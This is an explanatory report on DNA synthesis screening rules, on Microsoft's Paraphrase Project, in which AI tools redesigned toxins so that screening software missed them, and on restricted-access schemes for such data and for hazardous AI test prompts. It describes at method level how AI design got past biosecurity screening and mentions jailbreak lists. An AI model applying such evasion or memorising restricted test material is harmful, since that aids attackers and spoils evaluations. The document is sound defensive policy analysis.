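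Naming the suppliers that don't screen would put pressure on them, but it would also tell attackers where to go. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) proposes keeping enough uncertainty that a malicious customer can't easily identify a weak supplier. Monrad, Janika and Tessa want more than 80% of suppliers to screen both orders and customers by 2030, and 90% to identify dangerous sequences correctly in realistic tests. Publishing those overall percentages would show whether the industry was improving without revealing which suppliers had failed.

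### Rules in the United States, Britain and the European Union

The US government first published screening guidance in 2010, as a voluntary best practice (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026, *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies*). The 2024 framework tied screening to federal research money. It would have covered sequences of 200 letters or more from April 2025 and 50 or more from October 2026 (*A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs*). But in May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace the framework within 90 days.

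The replacement arrived on 5 November 2026, 15 months late. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that anyone who receives federal life-sciences funding will have to buy synthetic DNA and RNA from approved suppliers. The policy takes full effect in October 2027. Approved suppliers must:

- submit every order of 50 or more letters to screening software or a service that NIST has verified
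- verify their customers
- report flagged orders
- keep records for at least eight years

The policy also covers benchtop synthesisers, machines that make DNA in a customer's own laboratory. A new machine must normally block any job that a verified screener has not authorised. An institution that breaks the rules can lose its funding immediately and be ineligible for further funding for up to five years.

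This is a big improvement on the 2024 framework, which relied mainly on suppliers' own statements that they complied. NIST will test the screening tools and maintain the official list of dangerous sequences. If every verified screener gets a readable copy of the list, each copy will add to the risk of a leak, as happened with Microsoft's early warnings. NIST could publish the entries for well-known pathogens and offer oblivious matching for the few that need to stay secret.

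CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* says that the health department will publish a list of approved suppliers. The list makes it easier to guess which suppliers don't screen, but publishing it is reasonable because buyers need it to follow the rules. The risk would be smaller if every supplier had to qualify.

The new US policy on synthetic DNA does not cover privately funded work, which accounts for an estimated 25% of American research on human pathogens. According to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese account of reporting by the journal Science, Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University is also concerned about benchtop DNA synthesizers already in use, because the policy encourages trade-in schemes but doesn't require them. Drew Endy of Stanford University called the move to verified screening real progress, but said it was uncertain whether NIST would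 get the money to do so much work in so little time.

Two bills in Congress, S. 3741 and H.R. 10197, could extend screening beyond federally funded buyers. NTI wants Congress to combine them into one law that covers every supplier. NTI helped develop a screening tool, but support for mandatory screening extends well beyond NTI. Large American suppliers have endorsed legislation that covers the whole market, and researchers and former White House officials signed an open letter in June calling for mandatory screening (GEN's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026)).

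Britain and the EU have moved more slowly towards enforceable rules. The British government published voluntary screening guidance in October 2024. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed a Biotech Act that would make suppliers screen orders and customers. As of early December 2026, neither appears to have a general legal duty to screen in force. American rules may affect their suppliers sooner. In *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, Mehta and Hopkins (2026) argue that US market requirements could spread screening worldwide, because foreign suppliers will have to meet them to sell to American universities.

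### Could AI companies check prompts this way?

AI companies face the same problem, since their users' prompts are private and a list of hazardous questions or working jailbreaks is dangerous to share. An intermediary could protect such a list with a split key and let companies check prompts against it without giving them a copy.

Cost would probably not be the main obstacle. A 100-word prompt contains 93 overlapping runs of eight words, and each of SecureDNA's modest test servers could handle 4,400 base pairs a second. If checking a run of words took as much work as checking a base pair, a company receiving a billion such prompts a day would need about 250 of these servers at each key holder.

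Rewording an AI output defeats oblivious matching just as it defeats exact hashes. DNA screening can partly cope with small changes because changing a gene often damages it. SecureDNA's developers can predict which altered fragments would still work and add them to the list in advance. A 42-letter fragment has only 126 versions that differ by a single letter, few enough to list.

Language has no such limit. With only five suitable choices for each of its 14 words, the Marlow prompt would have about 6 billion versions. Cryptographic methods can compare two embeddings without revealing either, but they take much more computing power and would still need a well-chosen threshold.

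AI may eventually make DNA synthesis screening ineffective. Baum and colleagues expect this to happen once design tools can produce enough new proteins that do the same harm as known ones but have unfamiliar sequences. They suggest that developers keep these tools on their own servers, record the hazardous designs people make with them, and add those designs to the screening list.

DNA synthesis screening may be the best use of oblivious matching for dangerous AI outputs. If a model produced the sequence of a dangerous protein, its developer could add the sequence to the protected list, and suppliers could refuse to make it without learning what it was. Somebody would still have to check the entry, because a mistaken or malicious one could block legitimate research, and nobody could tell why by reading the protected list. Baum and colleagues suggest that a single approved curator could see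 each secret addition.

The method also suits hazardous test questions that must stay out of models' training data. A developer could check its training text for exact runs of words from a tester's private questions, without the tester seeing the text or the developer seeing the questions. A match would show the developer which passage to remove, but it would also reveal part of a question, so the tester should then replace that question.

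## The Paraphrase Project: restricted data behind a published paper

Software that screens DNA orders for similarity to known hazards can miss an unfamiliar sequence that does the same harm. In late 2023 two Microsoft researchers, Eric Horvitz and Bruce Wittmann, found that freely available AI tools could redesign a toxin so that screening software no longer recognised it. They kept this confidential while software makers fixed the problem, and published it in *Science* in October 2025. They gave the most sensitive data to IBBIS, the Geneva non-profit that makes the Common Mechanism, and IBBIS now decides who may see them.

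### A confidential fix

Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, needed a case study for a workshop on AI and biosecurity. He asked Wittmann whether existing tools could reword a toxic protein, as a writer paraphrases a sentence, and get it past screening. They started with the poison ricin. Four of the project's authors recall in a Microsoft Research podcast that the screening software at two large DNA suppliers, Twist Bioscience and Integrated DNA Technologies, missed thousands of redesigned versions.

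The researchers showed the result to a few trusted contacts, including some in government. A White House biosecurity official called it the first "zero day" in AI and biosecurity, using the software term for a flaw defenders do not yet know about. Horvitz consulted Microsoft's security staff and set up a response team like those that handle software flaws.

Microsoft's *The Paraphrase Project* describes how the team then decided whom else to tell. The team and Jacob Beal of RTX BBN, a company that makes screening software, agreed that anyone with the tools and expertise to repeat the experiment within a few hours was already close enough to the problem to include. This is a good test of how much a person would learn from a warning, but not of whether they would keep it secret.

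Wittmann says the major screening platforms had a fix within a week or two. But a fix for ricin might not work for other proteins, so the team kept testing and improving the software in confidence for ten months. The full study, *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann, Alexanian et al., 2025), covered 72 proteins, 62 of them toxins and ten from viruses. The team generated between a few hundred and a couple of thousand variants of each protein, about 70,000 in all, and tested them on four screening tools.

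Before the patches, the tools varied widely, and some flagged hardly any of the variants that seemed most likely to work. The team's December 2024 preprint, *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders*, reports that after the patches, the tools detected 97% of those variants on average. That is a large improvement, but the average could still include a weak tool. For example, three tools that caught everything and one that caught 88% would average 97%, and a supplier may rely on only one tool.

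In July 2024 the team told the members of the IGSC, the suppliers' consortium, about the flaw and explained where to get the updated software. The consortium has more than 40 members in ten countries. As with an embargo in software security, most of the people who had to act learned about the flaw only when a fix was available.

### What the tests could show

Nobody made any of the redesigned toxins. Microsoft's *Researchers find — and help fix — a hidden biosecurity threat* describes the experiment as a computer simulation. Software predicted the shape of each variant, and the team counted a variant as more likely to work if the prediction had high confidence and the shape was close to the original. The 97% is therefore a share of the variants predicted to be more likely to work, and many of them might be harmless.

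The direct way to find out would be to produce the toxins, but a later laboratory study used harmless proteins as stand-ins. Horvitz reports that the results were somewhat reassuring, because the design tools tested may not be good enough to make a protein that both works and evades the patched software. However, stand-ins may behave differently from toxins, and design tools are still improving.

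The team's follow-up paper of July 2026, which tested the patched tools on short pieces of the variants, also has limits. It used only variants that at least three of the four tools had already detected at full length, so it left out the ones hardest to detect. One tool missed many of the dangerous pieces and another wrongly flagged many harmless ones, though other versions from the same two providers did better. The paper identifies the providers only by number, so a DNA supplier can't use the results to choose a tool.

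### What IBBIS holds and who can get it

The team fixed the first flaw in about two weeks, then spent at least a year and a half deciding what to publish. Government agencies, biosecurity organisations and policy experts gave it conflicting advice. Some thought nobody could build defences without the details, while others wanted to share nothing. The team left sensitive details out of the manuscript and explained why, but Science's reviewers asked for some of them.

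The authors then asked whether publishing each item would make harm any easier, given that the design tools were already public. Tessa Alexanian, the technical lead at IBBIS and one of the authors, says this comparison let them release more. The final paper contains a lot of information that the preprint left out. Three sets of material remained restricted.

| Material | Who can see it | What it might save an attacker |
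|---|---|---|
| The paper, with the study's design and main results | Anyone | Little, in the authors' judgement |
| The redesigned protein sequences | People IBBIS approves | The work of setting up the design tools |
| The sequences, with a record of which ones the screening software flagged | People IBBIS approves | That work, and much trial and error |
| The complete code | People IBBIS approves | Most of the work of building the process |

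Applicants tell IBBIS who they are, where they work and why they want the material, and a committee of biosecurity experts reviews the request. Those without an institution can explain why they have none. Alexanian describes the approach as "not of what gets you in but what gets you out", meaning that IBBIS expects to approve most people with a reason to ask and looks for grounds to exclude the rest. It gives rejected applicants a list of reasons and lets them reply.

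Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* adds that approved users must sign a usage agreement with non-disclosure terms. Another trusted organisation can take over the scheme if IBBIS closes. Microsoft also gave IBBIS an endowment to fund the scheme permanently, which protects it from the kind of contract deadline that nearly interrupted the CVE catalogue.

An endowment still has to cover the scheme as it grows, and IBBIS already holds the data from the 2026 follow-up too. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026) describes an unnamed small organisation whose restricted material closely matches the Paraphrase data. The organisation expected to spend staff time checking every user, and possibly to pay legal fees related to its data agreements and export controls.

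IBBIS can also declassify material "when risks subside". This could happen if screening software becomes good enough to catch every variant in the collection, or if public AI tools become so capable that the restricted files no longer save an attacker any effort. In the second case the world would be more dangerous, but keeping the files secret would no longer help.

Neither IBBIS nor Microsoft appears to have published how many people have applied, how many received access or how long they waited. These figures would show whether other scientists are using the data, which is the main justification for the scheme.

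### Two wider proposals

Two proposals from early 2026 would apply similar controls across biology. *Biosecurity Data Levels*, published in Science in February as *Biological data governance in an age of AI*, would restrict some of the data that AI models learn from. Carter and Butchello's framework, published in January by the non-profit NTI, would restrict the models themselves. NTI also launched IBBIS as an independent body in 2024 (NTI).

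*Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) sets out the data levels in full. BDL-0 covers almost all biological data and carries no restrictions. BDL-4, the highest level, covers data on variants of potentially pandemic viruses that spread more easily, cause worse disease or evade immunity better than the natural virus. At BDL-2 and above, users would have to prove their identity, and at BDL-3 and above they would also need approval for each use.

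Data at the top two levels would stay in a "trusted research environment". A scientist sends her code to the secure computers that hold the data and receives only results that have passed a check. Health researchers in England already study patient records this way, although training a large AI model inside such a system would need far more computing power.

The argument for restricting data is that models seem to need it. The developers of Evo 2, a model trained on genomes, left out viruses that infect humans, animals and plants, and the model then did poorly on human viruses. But it improved when some of Bloomfield's co-authors trained it further on human viruses. *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute, similarly found that leaving data out works but that the effect may not survive further training. So removing data achieves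 little if other people can get the same data and train the model on it.

Data levels would apply only to new data, so they would not solve this for the viruses scientists have already sequenced. Bloomfield and colleagues also acknowledge that some models predict how well a virus will do from its sequence alone, without the laboratory measurements that the upper levels are meant to protect. If such predictions become common, they would have to revise the levels.

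They would lift the restrictions for any pathogen causing a significant outbreak, since doctors and vaccine developers need data quickly. This is probably right, but nobody can recall the data once the outbreak ends, so the exemption would in effect permanently release data on viruses that had just been shown to spread.

The NTI framework sorts AI tools into four risk levels and treats downloading a tool differently from using it on someone else's servers.

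| Risk of the tool | Who may download the full model | Who may use a hosted version |
|---|---|---|
| 1: very low | Anyone | Anyone |
| 2: low | Identifiable, legitimate users | Anyone |
| 3: medium | The same users, if they have a reason | Identifiable, legitimate users |
| 4: high | The same users, if they have a specific project that needs it | The same users, if they have a reason |

A hosted model needs lighter checks than a downloaded one because its owner can watch for unusual requests and cut off a user. Google DeepMind already does something like this with AlphaFold 3, which predicts the shapes of proteins. Anyone can use a version online, but only people with an academic or other non-commercial affiliation can download the model. Applicants to the Paraphrase scheme must meet roughly the same requirements that the framework would set for someone downloading a level 3 tool.

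Neither proposal is in force as a general system. Bloomfield and colleagues want Congress to create an independent Pathogen Data Board whose rules would bind private laboratories as well as those with government grants. The NTI framework relies on developers, funders and hosting platforms to adopt it. NTI plans to define the risk levels more clearly and build a platform to demonstrate managed access.

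Voluntary adoption may be slow in universities. In *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026), a University of Virginia academic who sits on promotion committees points out that these committees have only recently begun to reward scientists for releasing open software, and most would give no credit for a restricted release. The scientist would also have to keep the service running for years. Funders could change this fairly cheaply by paying for the hosting and counting a well-run restricted release as a publication.

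### Can other scientists check the results?

Readers of the Science paper can't rerun the study without permission, which is a drawback because science depends on people being able to check work they doubt. But a sceptic can apply to IBBIS for access, and the alternative was probably a vaguer paper. Alexanian says scientists who had signed a pledge on responsible protein design found the paper more convincing than earlier warnings because it contained real data.

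This reply is partly right, but it depends on the usage agreement. A sceptic who finds a serious mistake must be able to publish it, and a broad non-disclosure clause could stop her from giving the evidence. The agreement should let users publish their conclusions and any summary figures without asking permission, and should have a neutral expert settle disputes about the details.

The time the team took is also a drawback. James Diggans of Twist Bioscience wants someone to repeat the study every six months, because the design tools it used were two years old by the time the paper appeared. If each round took 18 months to clear for publication, three more would be waiting for clearance by the time the first came out. The researchers hope that having an example to follow will make the next team faster.

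### Unequal access

Suppose a virologist at a new institute in Malawi applies for restricted data. She has published little, she uses a personal email address, and the reviewer has never heard of her institute. A Harvard graduate student who knows much less about viruses would look safer to the reviewer. Carter and Butchello warn that legitimacy checks are often biased this way against people at newer and poorer institutions, particularly in the Global South.

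They suggest having a person judge each case instead of an automated check, accepting a reasonable explanation from applicants who lack the usual credentials, and making access free or cheap. They also argue that openness can be less equal than it looks, because a scientist without powerful computers can't run a model that anyone may download, but might be able to use a hosted version with a simple interface.

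The last argument is sound for AI tools but weaker for the Paraphrase data, which a scientist needs to examine directly. It also assumes that applicants trust whoever runs the service. One of the experts Carter and Butchello interviewed said that some scientists might not want to identify themselves because their research interests could make them targets of funding cuts or intimidation. Foreign scientists might avoid a platform run by an American government laboratory. IBBIS has an advantage here because it is independent and based in Switzerland.

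Flexible rules help unusual applicants but give the gatekeeper more discretion. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) has had this problem with its committees that control access to human genetic data. According to Bloomfield and colleagues, these committees can take months, some scientists find their decisions arbitrary, and appeals are difficult or impossible. The researchers' proposal for pathogen data therefore includes guaranteed deadlines and a neutral body to hear appeals.

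IBBIS gives reasons for a refusal, which is better than the NIH's record, but IBBIS also handles the applicant's reply. It also has a stake in some applications, because its technical lead co-wrote the paper and it makes its own screening software. A company with a competing product would have to ask IBBIS for the data it needed to improve that product, and a critic of the paper would have to ask IBBIS for data too. An outside appeal panel would deal with both problems, and it would cost little because there are few applicants.

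### Withholding what others can rebuild

The Paraphrase team used open-source tools, so a capable person could in principle repeat much of the work without asking anyone. The team accepts this, but restricted the files because a ready-made version might make harm easier, which is a modest but reasonable claim. The record of what each screening tool missed is probably the hardest part to recreate, because the companies that make and use those tools cooperated with the team.

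Code is becoming much easier to recreate. *ReproBAIT* (Muthupandiyan, Dur and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI coding agents could rebuild biological AI tools from limited descriptions. The agents had training data and a fixed budget of time and computing power, but no internet access. They came close to the original ProteinMPNN, which designs protein sequences, on one measure. They also matched or beat the published results on one measure for a molecule-design tool whose code is not public. No agent clearly succeeded in rebuilding RFdiffusion3, a more complex protein-design tool.

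Giving the agents the full paper instead of just the abstract helped only modestly with ProteinMPNN and made no consistent difference with the other tools. This suggests that cutting technical details from a paper may protect a tool less than its developers expect. But the agents may have partly remembered the open-source tools from their own training, and the researchers gave them training data that a real attacker might not have. *ReproBAIT* concludes that withholding code is not enough to ensure control over a tool, and that controls on data deserve more study.

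The code may therefore be the first of IBBIS's three restricted sets to lose its value as a secret, even though it is the most powerful of them today, so the committee should review each set separately. Each year, it could also have an AI agent try to rebuild the code from the public paper in a secure system, and consider releasing the code once the agent reliably succeeds.

### The same scheme for hazardous test prompts

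Suppose a group of experts writes 500 questions about biological weapons that no AI model should answer. Testers need such a list, but it must be kept from attackers and out of models' training data. The Paraphrase scheme would work for this list with a few changes.

The public would get the broad subjects, the scoring method and each model's result. The questions would be restricted. A record of which models answered which questions would be more sensitive, because an attacker could use it to choose a model. The grading notes would need the strictest control, because they describe what a correct answer contains and would be useful even to someone without an AI model.

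An AI company should not hold the collection, because it could train its own model on the questions and then outscore its rivals. IBBIS would be a natural holder for the biology questions, as it already has a review committee and a procedure. It would be less suitable for nuclear questions, because the grading notes might be classified, in which case a government laboratory would have to keep them.

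Few people would qualify to receive the questions under the NTI framework's strictest requirement, a specific project that needs the material. Government testers and independent evaluators would usually have such a project. Safety engineers at AI companies would too, but a company that trains its classifier on the questions can no longer use them to measure how well the classifier works. The holder could give developers 250 questions for training and keep the other 250 for testing.

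Most other people would need only a score. A small company in Malawi that had adapted an open model for local clinics could send the model to the holder's secure computers and get back a single number. The holder would not have to investigate the company closely, because the company would never see a question. The holder would still have to limit how many models each applicant could submit, or attackers could use the service to find the model that would help them most.

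Models that run only on their developer's servers are harder to test, because the questions must be sent to the developer. A contract could require the developer to delete the questions and not train on them, but the holder would struggle to check that it had complied. The safest course is to treat all questions sent this way as partly exposed and replace some after every round.

It is harder to say when the holder could open the collection. The Paraphrase team could speak publicly once suppliers had the patches, but no patch makes a question about weapons safe to publish. Even if every new model refused to answer, people could still ask older models they had downloaded. The holder should remove a leaked question from the test but need not confirm publicly that it was genuine.

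The holder could review every question once a year and ask, as the Paraphrase Project did, whether publishing it now would make harm any easier. Some questions could then be published because textbooks had since covered the subject. Once a developer had withdrawn a model that was never available for download, the holder could disclose which questions that model had answered, even if the questions themselves were still restricted. Grading notes that describe a working weapon might have to stay restricted for as long as the weapon would work.
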